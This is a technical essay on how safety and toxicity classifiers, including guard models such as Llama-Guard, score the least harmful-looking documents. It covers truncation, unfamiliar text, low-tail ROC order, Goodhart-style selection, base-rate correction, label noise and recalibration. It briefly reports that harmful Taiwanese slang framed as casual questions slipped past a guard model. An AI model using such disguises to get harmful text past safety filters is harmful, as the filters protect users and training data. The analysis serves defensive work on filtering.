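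Some scores depend on length even when the model reads the whole text at once. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, hides a text and estimates how well it can reconstruct it under the labels "unsafe" and "safe". Its score is the log-likelihood under "unsafe" minus the log-likelihood under "safe". Unless the developer corrects for length, small differences add up over the tokens. If each token is about 1% more likely under "safe", the score is −1 for 100 tokens and −10 for 1,000. If these scores are treated as log-odds, the same kind of text has a 0.27 probability of being unsafe at 100 tokens and a 0.00005 probability at 1,000.

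The crudest way to handle a long text is to cut it off. A classifier that reads only the first 2,048 tokens of a 100,000-token book sees about 2% of it, so a very low score reflects only that part. Truncation can also cause false alarms. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes that cutting a word in the middle can leave a rude word, which may trigger a toxicity classifier. In that paper, human raters and the classifier tended to agree more on longer texts.

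### Text unlike the training data

A classifier scores everything in a web collection, including source code, tables, scanned books and text in many languages, whether or not it was trained on anything similar. Harmless but unfamiliar text often scores too high. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, tested five detectors on 6,533 comments about program code and 4,140 chat messages between developers. All five performed markedly worse than on ordinary online comments, especially on the more formal code reviews. One cause was technical vocabulary, such as "kill" for stopping a process and "dump" for copying out memory. Retraining two of the detectors on such text improved them considerably.

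Scanned text causes similar errors. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) applied a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text to Common Corpus, which consists largely of digitized books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. The classifier tended to give higher scores to texts with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". They trained a new classifier for the collection.

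Even in familiar kinds of text, irrelevant features can affect how a classifier ranks harmless items. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. These are yes-or-no decisions rather than low scores, but a classifier with the same bias would score a friendly reply containing "you" as more toxic than a neutral remark without it.

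For a filter that keeps everything in the low tail, the more dangerous error is a low score for harmful text. *TWGuard* reports that its base model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, missed 58 of 133 unsafe Taiwanese prompts. About 69% of the missed prompts used a local slang format that presents insults or harmful requests as casual questions. After further training on Taiwanese text, the model caught 94% of the unsafe prompts. The two guard models that performed best at a threshold near 0.1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* were also working outside English, on Southeast Asian languages and topics. This suggests that harmful text in less familiar languages often scores below 0.5, though other explanations are possible. IBM says it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English.

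A classifier can score unfamiliar text as low as text that resembles thousands of its training examples. In the simplest classifiers, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the text's features, such as word counts. If a text has twice as much of every feature as anything in the training data, its log-odds roughly double. A change from −4 to −8, for example, lowers the score from 0.018 to 0.0003, even though no training example supports the lower score. Many simple neural networks extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. Modern language models rescale their internal values, which limits this effect, but log loss still doesn't constrain scores for kinds of text that are missing from the training data.

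*Deep Ignorance* faced this problem because its expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers. The paper warns that a classifier trained only on these might struggle with other kinds of text. Its training data therefore also included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and about 75,000 web documents labelled by another model. These additions brought the training data closer to the text the filter would process.

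## When the order of low scores is informative

Sorting documents by score is useful in the low tail only if documents with lower scores are harmful less often. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful documents that get a given score divided by the share of harmless documents that get it. If 0.2% of harmful documents and 2% of harmless ones score about 0.0004, the likelihood ratio at that score is 0.1. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of harm in the whole collection gives the odds of harm at that score. If 0.1% of the collection is harmful, about one in 10,000 documents scoring 0.0004 would be harmful.

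The base rate affects every score equally, so only the likelihood ratio can make one score more suspicious than another. Sorting documents by score puts them in the right order where the ratio rises with the score, is no better than shuffling them where the ratio is constant, and puts them in reverse order where it falls.

### The upper right corner of the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the likelihood ratio changes across the range of scores. For each threshold, it plots the share of harmful documents removed (the recall) against the share of harmless documents removed. The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that the filter removes nothing, and ends in the upper right corner, where the filter removes everything. In the invented collection of a million documents, a threshold of 0.01 removed 90% of the harmful documents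 and 4.9% of the harmless ones. The low tail is the part of the curve from that point to the upper right corner.

As the threshold drops by a small step, the ROC curve rises by the share of all harmful documents that score within that step and moves right by the share of all harmless ones. Its slope is therefore the likelihood ratio at that score. In the invented collection, the low tail contains 10% of the harmful documents and 95.1% of the harmless ones, so the curve's average slope there is 0.105.

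*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proves that three conditions are equivalent: the curve is concave (it never gets steeper from left to right), the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) adds that the curve is a straight line wherever the likelihood ratio is constant. With enough labelled documents, a developer could tell from the shape of the curve's upper right corner whether the lowest scores are in the right order.

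### What a high AUC hides

Most evaluations summarize the ROC curve by the area under it (AUC). Hanley and McNeil show in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the AUC equals the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the invented collection, the AUC was still about 0.95 even though the low tail was in random order. The table shows other cases, also with 4.9% of the harmless documents removed and perfect order above the threshold.

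| Order below the threshold | AUC if recall is 90% | AUC if recall is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| Random | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| Exactly backwards | 0.900 | 0.990 |

An AUC of 0.90 is "strong" on the verbal scale that Gneiting and Vogel propose, and the classifier here has that AUC even though its lowest scores are all in the wrong order. The problem gets worse as classifiers improve, because catching more harmful documents leaves fewer below the threshold to affect the AUC.

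A partial AUC measures the area under only part of the curve. Researchers often start at the left edge, which covers the highest scores and leaves out the low tail, as in the formula in *Binormal model*, a chapter of an online textbook on evaluating medical image readers. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives a formula for the area between any two false-alarm rates, which could cover the low tail. It is simpler to compute an ordinary AUC using only the documents below the threshold. This AUC would be 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three rows of the table, whatever the recall.

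The *Binormal model* chapter simulates 10,000 pairs of positive and negative cases, then removes the order of the low scores by giving every case below a cutoff the same score. The AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.83, with 31% of the positive cases below the cutoff. Guard models that round their lowest scores to 0 lose information in the same way, although the loss is smaller if few harmful documents score that low.

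### Two bell curves with different widths

A simple model shows how the order of low scores can reverse. Suppose that the positions of harmless documents on a scale like log-odds follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful documents follow a bell curve with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The likelihood ratio at position x is the height of the second curve divided by the height of the first:

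LR(x) = (1/1.5) × exp(x²/2 − (x − 2.5)²/4.5).

The exponent is a parabola with its lowest point at x = −2. Below that, the likelihood ratio rises again, because the wider curve falls off more slowly than the narrower one.

| Position x | Likelihood ratio | Harmful, if the base rate is 0.1% | Harmless documents below x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 1 in 215 | 97.7% |
| 0 | 0.17 | 1 in 6,000 | 50% |
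| −1 | 0.072 | 1 in 13,800 | 16% |
| −2 | 0.055 | 1 in 18,300 | 2.3% |
| −3 | 0.072 | 1 in 13,800 | 0.13% |
| −4 | 0.17 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.003% |

A document that scores −4 is as suspicious as one that scores 0. This classifier's AUC is 0.917 overall, but only about 0.59 among documents that score below 0 and about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, among those below −2. If both curves had a standard deviation of 1, a lower score would always mean a less suspicious document, and one at −4 would be about 22,000 times less suspicious than one at 0.

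The reversal affects little harmful material. In a collection of a million documents with 1,000 harmful ones, only one or two harmful documents would score below −2, among about 22,700 harmless ones. It matters more that the likelihood ratio is nearly constant around its minimum, staying between 0.055 and 0.072 for scores from −3 to −1. About 16% of the harmless documents fall in that range, where the order of scores gives almost no information about which documents are harmful.

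The binormal model can still apply when scores pile up near zero and look nothing like a bell curve, as real scores do. It requires only that some stretching or squeezing of the scale would turn both groups' scores into bell curves. The *Binormal model* chapter points out that such a change leaves the ranking and the ROC curve unchanged.

### Is the reversal real?

Specialists in medical imaging call ROC curves with this flaw "improper". Hillis and Berbaum (2011), in *Using the Mean-to-Sigma Ratio as a Measure of the Improperness*, measure it by dividing the difference between the two means by the difference between the two standard deviations. According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, Hillis and Berbaum consider the flaw noticeable when this ratio is below 2. The ratio is 5 in the example above, so the flaw would not be noticeable on an ordinary plot. Swets (1986), in *Form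 of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, describes such flaws as usually small and "at the edges of the graph". But a very low threshold operates at one of those edges, and in a collection of a billion documents, about 23 million would score below −2.

Different widths are common in practice. Swets collected ROC curves from many fields and estimated the ratio of the standard deviation of negative cases' scores to that of positive cases' scores. The ratio was 0.61 for CT scans of the brain and about 0.7 for people recognizing words from a list, close to the 0.67 of the example. In searches for relevant documents, however, it was mostly between 1.0 and 1.3, so the scores of relevant documents varied less than those of irrelevant ones. In that case, the lowest scores stay in the right order, and any reversal occurs among the highest.

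Swets suggests that the few documents relevant to a query resemble each other more than the many irrelevant ones do. A filter for a single topic, such as the biothreat filter in *Deep Ignorance*, may be similar to document search in this way. A classifier for everything toxic, from slurs to veiled threats, may be more like the brain scans. But the search studies were small. One ran 35 queries on 82 documents, which is far too few to show what happens among the lowest 0.1% of scores.

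Variety among positive cases is a likely reason for the wider curve. The *Binormal model* chapter explains that when abnormalities differ in how visible they are, their combined ratings spread out more. The same could happen with scores for different kinds of harm. If three equally common kinds had mean scores of 1, 2.5 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, their combined scores would have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58, almost the same as in the example.

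With these three kinds, the likelihood ratio still falls with the score, from 0.22 at 0 to 0.004 at −4, so variety alone doesn't reverse the order. The order reverses only when someone replaces the three narrow curves with one wide curve. The *Binormal model* chapter treats improper curves as artifacts of curve fitting, because expert readers are unlikely to do worse than chance.

A real reversal requires some harmful documents to look more harmless than typical harmless ones, but very few are enough. Suppose that 99% of harmful documents have a mean score of 2.5 and the other 1%, written to look innocent, have a mean of −1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio falls from 0.050 at 0 to 0.020 at −1, then rises to 0.045 at −2 and 0.33 at −4. Radiologists rarely see deliberately disguised abnormalities, but safety classifiers do receive disguised text, such as the Taiwanese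 slang that presents insults as casual questions.

If the likelihood ratio were known at every score, a reversal would be easy to fix. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) shows that ranking by the likelihood ratio always gives a proper curve, even when the original score doesn't. In 1999, Metz and Pan used this idea in a "proper" version of the two-bell-curve model, which would give a document scoring −4 the same rank as one scoring 0. *Three proper ROC fits*, another chapter of the imaging textbook, compares their model with two other proper models on 14 datasets and finds that all three give nearly the same AUC. For a safety classifier, the likelihood ratio is hard to measure in the low tail because it takes many labelled documents from that tail.

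### Harm the classifier never learned

Harmful documents don't have to look unusually innocent to make low scores uninformative. It is enough for the classifier to miss what is harmful about them. Suppose that 98% of harmful documents belong to kinds that the classifier has learned very well, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 2% are of a kind it never learned, so their scores are distributed exactly like those of harmless documents. The likelihood ratio is then

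LR(x) = 0.98 × exp(4x − 8) + 0.02.

The first term quickly vanishes as the score falls, but the second remains, so the likelihood ratio never drops below 0.02. At a base rate of 0.1%, at least one in about 50,000 documents at any given score is harmful.

The table applies this to a million documents, of which 980 are harmful in ways the classifier recognizes and 20 in ways it doesn't.

| Harmless documents removed | Recognized harm still in the data | Unrecognized harm still in the data |
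|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 19.8 |
| 5% | 9 | 19 |
| 20% | 1 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 90% | 0 | 2 |

A threshold that removes 5% of the harmless documents catches nearly all the recognized harmful ones but, on average, only one of the 20 unrecognized ones. A threshold above the bulk of the data can't do better. Lowering it further removes unrecognized harmful documents only in proportion to the data removed. Raising the share of harmless documents removed from 50% to 90% discards about 400,000 more of them to catch eight more harmful ones, the same rate as discarding documents at random. In this range, the ROC curve is practically a straight line and a calibration curve fitted to the scores would be flat, even though the overall AUC is 0.988.

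*Formal contaminated binormal model and fits of the model* (Dorfman and Berbaum, 2001) proposed the same kind of mixture for radiology. In this model, the reader picks up no information about some abnormalities and rates those images like normal ones. In *Three proper ROC fits*, fits of the model to two readers' ratings imply that one missed the signal entirely in about 21% of abnormal images and the other in about 12%. The 2% in the example is low by comparison, though medical images are a poor guide to the exact share for text.

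Some radiology models also allow for cases with no graded score. *Search and classification performances* describes a model whose ROC curve stops short of the upper right corner even at the lowest possible threshold. A guard model that rounds thousands of scores to exactly 0 has the same limit.

### Selecting the most harmless-looking documents

A developer who keeps only documents scoring below 0.0001 is selecting the ones the classifier rates most harmless. The most extreme of these may score so low because of the classifier's errors. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

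*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes this kind of selection mathematically. It is about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, but the result applies to other noisy scores. Each item has a true quality V and a measured quality U = V + X, where X is the error. Someone keeps only the items for which U exceeds a threshold t. The paper studies the average V of these items as t becomes very high.

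Whether the order of low scores is informative depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, the probability of an error drops rapidly as its size increases. An extreme U then usually combines high quality with a fairly large error, since either one alone would have to be extraordinarily large. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the average quality of the selected items grows without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme U most likely comes from a single huge error. If the tail of the quality V is sufficiently lighter than that of the error X, the average quality of the selected items falls back to the average of all items.

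Both results assume that errors are independent of quality, and the encouraging one also assumes that quality has no upper limit. Harmlessness does have a limit, since a tomato recipe can't be much more harmless than a bus timetable. In the simplest case, V is 1 for harmless documents and 0 for harmful ones. A harmless document passes if X is at least t − 1, and a harmful one if X is at least t. The likelihood ratio among the selected documents is therefore

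P(X ≥ t) / P(X ≥ t − 1).

For errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this ratio is 0.009 at t = 5 and keeps shrinking as t grows, so the selected documents become almost purely harmless. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³, the ratio is 0.51 at t = 5 and 0.94 at t = 50. At t = 50, the selected documents are nearly as likely to be harmful as documents picked at random, and the limit on harmlessness does not prevent this.

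Strictly speaking, no finite collection of documents has heavy-tailed errors, because its largest error is finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore call errors effectively heavy-tailed if they are large enough and fit a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover. Light-tailed errors can cause the same problem over a limited range. Suppose that true harmlessness has a standard deviation of 1 across documents, and so do the classifier's errors, except that for one document in 1,000, perhaps a badly scanned table, the errors have a standard deviation of 10. Documents with a measured harmlessness above 3 then have an average true harmlessness of 1.7. For those measured above 6, the average is only 0.24, because 96% of them come from the small group with large errors.

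Independence is the weakest assumption for a safety classifier. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post on the same results, objects that measures usually fail because they behave differently in different domains, not because of independent noise. Classifiers do behave differently on program code, old newspapers and slang. Kwa and colleagues give an example of dependence in which errors follow a bell curve for items of middling quality and are zero for all others. Only the middling items receive errors that lift them to the top, so the average quality of the selected items falls back to the overall average. A classifier that is precise on plainly harmless text and erratic on ambiguous text could fail in this way.

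The evidence on real networks is limited but mildly encouraging. When Kwa and colleagues ran the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by a language model, its scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. The result was ambiguous on random strings of tokens. They also note that earlier experiments found that strong selection made answers worse, and they think dependence between error and quality explains this.

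These results mainly concern selecting a small group of documents with extreme scores. A filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% keeps the other 95%, so a few wrongly scored documents at the very bottom make little difference. The risk is much greater for a developer who treats the lowest-scoring 1% as an especially safe subset.

### The case for an informative tail

Low scores should also be in roughly the right order, because classifiers learn from many partial clues, and some harmless documents contain more of these than others. A page about pesticide poisoning shares more vocabulary with a text on chemical weapons than a page about repotting tomatoes does. If the first scores 0.004 and the second 0.0004, the difference is informative, because a collection of pages like the first will probably contain more harmful material, including mild or partial cases that the labellers might have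 disagreed about.

Training also works against the reversal in the two-bell-curve model. If a classifier learned the true likelihood ratio and used its logarithm as the position x, LR(x) would equal e^x by definition. Two bell curves can satisfy this only if they have the same width. Unequal widths therefore mean that the classifier hasn't fully learned the difference between the two groups, and correcting this lowers its log loss during training. *Three proper ROC fits* cites a theorem that ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible AUC, so a classifier that gets closer to the true ratio also ranks better overall. However, the reduction in loss is very small at low scores, and there is none for kinds of harm that are missing from the training data.

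Order is therefore most likely to be informative in the upper part of the low tail. In the example with 2% unrecognized harm, the recognized kinds account for most of the harm at positions above about 1.03. Below that boundary, unrecognized harm dominates, and even the lowest score can at most halve the likelihood ratio from its value at the boundary. About 85% of the harmless documents are in this lower region. If only 0.02% of harm were unrecognized, the boundary would move down to about −0.13, and order would be useful for roughly half of the documents now below it.

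## Turning low scores into probabilities

Even when a classifier ranks its lowest-scoring documents correctly, the scores seldom match how often those documents are harmful. Developers usually train the classifier on data with a much larger share of harmful documents than the data it will filter, and some of the training labels are wrong. An exact formula corrects for the difference in shares if certain assumptions hold, but wrong labels are much harder to correct for.

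### Correcting for the base rate

The odds that a document is harmful equal its likelihood ratio times the odds of harm in the whole collection. Call the likelihood ratio L, the share of harmful documents in the training data π_t, and their share in the collection to be filtered π_u. An ideally trained classifier learns the odds L × π_t/(1 − π_t). In the new collection, the correct odds for the same document are L × π_u/(1 − π_u). Dividing one by the other removes L, and taking logarithms gives

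correct log-odds = learned log-odds + ln(π_u/(1 − π_u)) − ln(π_t/(1 − π_t)).

The correction therefore adds the same constant to every document's log-odds. If half the training data is harmful and the filter runs on a collection where 0.1% is harmful, the constant is −6.9. A score of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.6, which the correction lowers to −11.5, a probability of about 0.00001.

| Raw score | Corrected probability of harm |
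|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 0.0004 | 1 in 2.5 million |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula and stresses that it applies to true probabilities. The formula converts a correct probability for one base rate into a correct one for another, but it does not fix a score that was already wrong for the training data.

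Political scientists use the same correction. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a dataset of 303,814 pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend keeping all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the log-odds. With equal numbers of each, this means subtracting 5.7. The alternative is to weight the examples during training. If half the training data is harmful and the base rate is 0.1%, each harmful document gets a weight of 0.002 and each harmless one 1.998. Weighting works better when the model has the wrong form, while the correction makes slightly better use of the data when the form is right.

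### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that harmful documents look the same in training and in use, that harmless ones do too, and that only their proportions differ. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, note that this requires choosing training examples by their labels alone. King and Zeng warn against comparing a hospital's liver cancer patients with a random sample of people without the disease, because the patients also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A developer who takes harmful examples from scientific papers and harmless ones from web pages would make the same mistake, and the classifier would partly learn to tell papers from web pages.

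A classifier's scores need no correction when the developer chooses training documents by their content. Suppose a developer labels only documents that an earlier model scored as ambiguous, and half turn out to be harmful. This choice doesn't change how often documents with a given text are harmful, so applying the formula would make the new classifier's low scores about a thousand times too low. Real training sets often mix both kinds of selection, so the share of harmful training documents alone does not determine the right correction.

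Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when the wrong assumption is chosen. In one test, the share of positive items at each score stayed fixed while the mix of scores changed. A method that assumed the score distribution within each class stayed fixed estimated that 98% of items were positive, when the true share was 33%. In a similar test with a stronger classifier, the estimate was 63% and the true share was 60%. Even a strong classifier is weak in parts of the low tail where the likelihood ratio barely changes, so errors there could be large.

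The base-rate formula can also fail when the training data includes synthetic examples. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested SMOTE, which creates new positive examples by interpolating between existing ones. The formula did not correct the resulting scores, because the positive examples no longer looked like real ones. Harmful training documents written by a language model could cause the same problem.

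Randomly discarding negative examples changes only the class proportions, but it can leave very little data. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, Liu found that balancing the classes this way raised the average gap between score and observed frequency from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the training sets, which had about 50 examples. However, the control experiment also used balanced data, so it cannot separate the effect of having little data from the effect of the wrong base rate.

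The formula also needs the base rate of the new collection, which is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores. They correct every score using the training base rate, take the average of the corrected scores as a new estimate, and repeat with that estimate until it settles. In one test, they trained a small neural network on balanced data and applied it to 1,000 cases, 10% of them positive. The estimate averaged 14.7%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Even a tenth of that error would be several times larger than a base rate of 0.1%.

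A shortage of harmful examples causes a further, usually smaller, error. King and Zeng show that logistic regression, which computes log-odds as a weighted sum of features, tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. A small sample of harmful documents seldom includes the most innocent-looking ones, so the model learns too little about them. For a model in which only the constant term is unknown, King and Zeng's rough formula implies that the log-odds of a rare event are too low by about 1/(2m), where m is the number of harmful examples. This makes low probabilities about 10% too low with five harmful examples and 2.5% too low with twenty. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) explains that the error depends on the number of rare cases rather than their rarity, so 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 are not.

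### Wrong labels put a floor under the scores

Suppose that labellers mark a share ε of harmless documents as harmful and a share δ of harmful documents as harmless. If a document has probability p of being harmful, the probability q that it has a harmful label is

q = (1 − δ)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − ε − δ)p.

The classifier learns q, which cannot fall below ε as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. If ε is 0.5% and δ is zero, a document with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful should score 0.00510, and a document with a 1 in 100,000 chance should score 0.00501. A tenfold difference in risk therefore changes the score by only about 2%. Label smoothing deliberately creates the same kind of floor.

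In principle, a developer could subtract ε from the score, but even a small error in ε would ruin the result. If the true error rate is 0.49% and the developer subtracts 0.5%, a document with a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful gets a corrected score of zero.

When harm is rare, harmless documents mislabelled as harmful can also outnumber the harmful ones. In a random sample of a million documents, 1,000 of them harmful, an error rate of 0.5% adds about 5,000 false harmful labels, so about five in six documents labelled harmful would be harmless.

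Real labelling errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A labeller is more likely to misjudge a page about pesticide poisoning than a bus timetable, so the floor should be lower for plainly harmless text. A classifier can also score a kind of document below the floor if its training data happens to contain no mislabelled examples of it. But such a score is not a measured frequency. In the war-film example, OpenAI's score of 0.00000007 for instructions for self-harm would imply that fewer than one in 14 million similar images had a harmful label, rightly or wrongly, and no plausible labelling effort is large or accurate enough to establish a rate that low.

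### The share of raters who object

Even carefully collected labels can measure different things. Wu and Resnick asked five crowdworkers whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make readers likely to leave a discussion. They used the majority verdict as the label. If each rater independently has probability r of calling a comment toxic, the chance of a toxic majority is

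10r³(1 − r)² + 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵.

| Share of raters who would call it toxic | Chance that most of five raters do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.001% |

A classifier trained on individual votes should score the last comment 0.01, while one trained on majority verdicts should score it 0.00001. The scores of a million such comments would add up to 10,000 with the first classifier and about 10 with the second.

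For toxicity, which Wu and Resnick define by readers' likely reactions, the share of raters who object may be what a developer wants to know. But whether a text would help someone build a weapon does not depend on raters' opinions. If 1% of raters call a harmless chemistry page dangerous, that 1% measures their mistakes, and the page's probability of being harmful may be far lower.

### Six ways to recalibrate

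To recalibrate a classifier, the developer fits a correction to newly labelled documents that were not in the classifier's training data. Errors in these labels carry over into the corrected probabilities. In the table, s is the raw score, z is its log-odds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds to a probability. The other letters are settings that the developer fits.

| Method | Recalibrated probability | Behaviour near zero |
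|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | Roughly s^(1/T) |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | σ(Az + B) | Roughly e^B × s^A |
| Platt scaling on raw scores | σ(ws + v) | Levels off at σ(v) |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c) | Roughly e^c × s^a |
| Histogram binning | Share of harmful labels in the score's bin | One value per bin, often 0 |
| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting step function that never falls | Long flat steps, the lowest often at 0 |
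| Venn–Abers prediction | Two values, from two isotonic fits | Lower value often 0, upper value above 0 |

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong base rate. A temperature of 2 raises a score of 0.4 only to 0.45, but it raises 0.0001 to 0.0099, about a hundredfold.

Middling scores can easily determine the temperature. A document's pull on the fit is its log-odds times the gap between its score and its label. At the start of the fit, a harmless document scoring 0.4 pulls about 180 times as hard as one scoring 0.0001. A harmful document scoring 0.0001 would pull even harder, and in the opposite direction, but a typical calibration set may not contain one. Without one, the fit adjusts the lowest scores using whatever temperature works for scores near 0.5.

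Platt scaling adds a constant, so it can correct the base rate as well. With A = 1, it is exactly the correction derived above. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to the log-odds, which keeps low scores distinct, whereas applying it to the raw scores makes them nearly equal. For example, with slope w = 10 and constant v = −6, raw scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 become 0.0025 and 0.0027.

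According to *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), Platt scaling's form is justified if the scores of harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of the same width. If the widths differ, the true log-odds follow a parabola, as in the earlier two-bell-curve example, and Platt scaling's straight line can't fit both ends.

To guard against overconfidence, Platt also proposed replacing the label 0 with 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of negative examples, as *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes. With 1,000 harmless documents, the target is about 0.001, which discourages the fit from producing probabilities far below that.

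Beta calibration has separate parameters for the low and high ends of the scale, a and b. Near zero, the term with b almost vanishes, so documents with very high scores affect the low tail less than they do in Platt scaling. Middling scores still affect the low tail because they help determine a and the intercept, c.

Zadrozny and Elkan introduced histogram binning in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. But with ten equal-width bins, as in an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, every score below 0.1 gets the same probability. Narrower bins separate the low scores, but some soon contain no harmful documents and so get a probability of 0.

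### Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It sorts the documents by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of harmful documents would otherwise fall as the score rises. Take 9,000 calibration documents that score below 0.01, sorted from lowest to highest, with harmful ones only at positions 3,000 and 8,000. If harm is more common above 0.01, the fit has three steps in this range:

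| Positions | Harmful documents | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,999 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 to 7,999 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8,000 to 9,000 | 1 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The fit gives 5,000 documents the same nonzero probability because one of them is harmful. If a labeller had marked that document harmless, all 5,000 would get a probability of 0. Silva Filho and colleagues note that developers commonly replace such zeros with a small positive number. The lowest probabilities then depend on which number the developer chooses.

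Venn–Abers prediction shows how much one added document can change the fit. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) add the new document to the data labelled harmless, retrain the classifier and refit the isotonic regression, then repeat this with the document labelled harmful. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that needs less computation because it repeats only the isotonic fit.

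Suppose the new document scores lower than all 9,000 in the example. It gets a probability of 0 if it is labelled harmless. If it is labelled harmful, it merges with the first 7,999 documents into a group of 8,000 that contains two harmful ones, so the interval runs from 0 to one in 4,000. This interval reflects uncertainty that a single 0 leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the risk is one in 5,000 or one in 5 million.

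Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two values is perfectly calibrated if all the documents are independent draws from the same source. It is the upper value if the document turns out to be harmful and the lower one if it is harmless, so nobody can know in advance which to use. They recommend keeping both values because the distance between them indicates the uncertainty. Developers who need one number can use p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), where p₀ is the lower value and p₁ the upper. When both values are near zero, the result is almost equal to the upper value, so adding up the results over many documents may greatly overstate the number of harmful documents.

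### Which method works best?

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared several of these methods on 21 kinds of classifier. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression slightly increased log loss, although it reduced the average squared error by 3.7%. The zeros it assigns are a likely reason, because a positive item given a probability of 0 has an infinite log loss but a squared error of only 1.

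No method was best in every case, and recalibration often made the strongest classifiers worse. These results are weak evidence about probabilities near one in 10,000, because the data were tables rather than text and the averages cover the whole range of scores.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) studies calibration in the tail, but for very high values in forecasts of continuous quantities. With only about five calibration cases in the tail, flexible corrections worsened forecasts that were accurate or moderately wrong. Corrections that stayed closer to the original forecast improved the moderately wrong ones. When forecasts were badly wrong, every method improved calibration. By analogy, a developer with five harmful documents in the low tail should make large corrections only if the raw scores are clearly far off.

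### Recalibration and order

The base-rate correction, temperature scaling, and Platt and beta calibration with positive settings are all strictly increasing functions, so they cannot change the ranking of documents. A filter that removes the top 5% still removes the same documents, and the reversed order in the two-bell-curve example stays reversed. Histogram binning can in principle reverse the order of whole bins, but only if the developer has enough labels to measure each bin. Isotonic regression can only turn a reversal into a tie.

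Some classifiers don't need recalibration. Elkan observes that naive Bayes classifiers usually give scores too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank items correctly, and suggests finding a good threshold for them by experiment.

Converting scores to probabilities with a different increasing function for each group of documents can change the overall order. Suppose an English and a Thai document both score 0.001, but Thai documents with that score are harmful far more often than English ones. Separate functions for each language would rank the Thai document higher, while a single function for all languages would leave the two tied.

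### Multicalibration

A classifier can be calibrated overall but badly wrong for particular groups. Suppose every document in a collection scores 0.001 and one in 1,000 is harmful. English documents make up 90% of the collection, and one in 10,000 of them is harmful. The other 10% are in Thai, and about one in 110 of them is harmful. The score is then ten times too high for English and nine times too low for Thai. Wu and Resnick found a milder difference of this kind in Perspective API, where a comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

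Multicalibration requires scores to match frequencies within many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as Thai documents and forum posts. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it as a limit on the error for every group and every range of scores:

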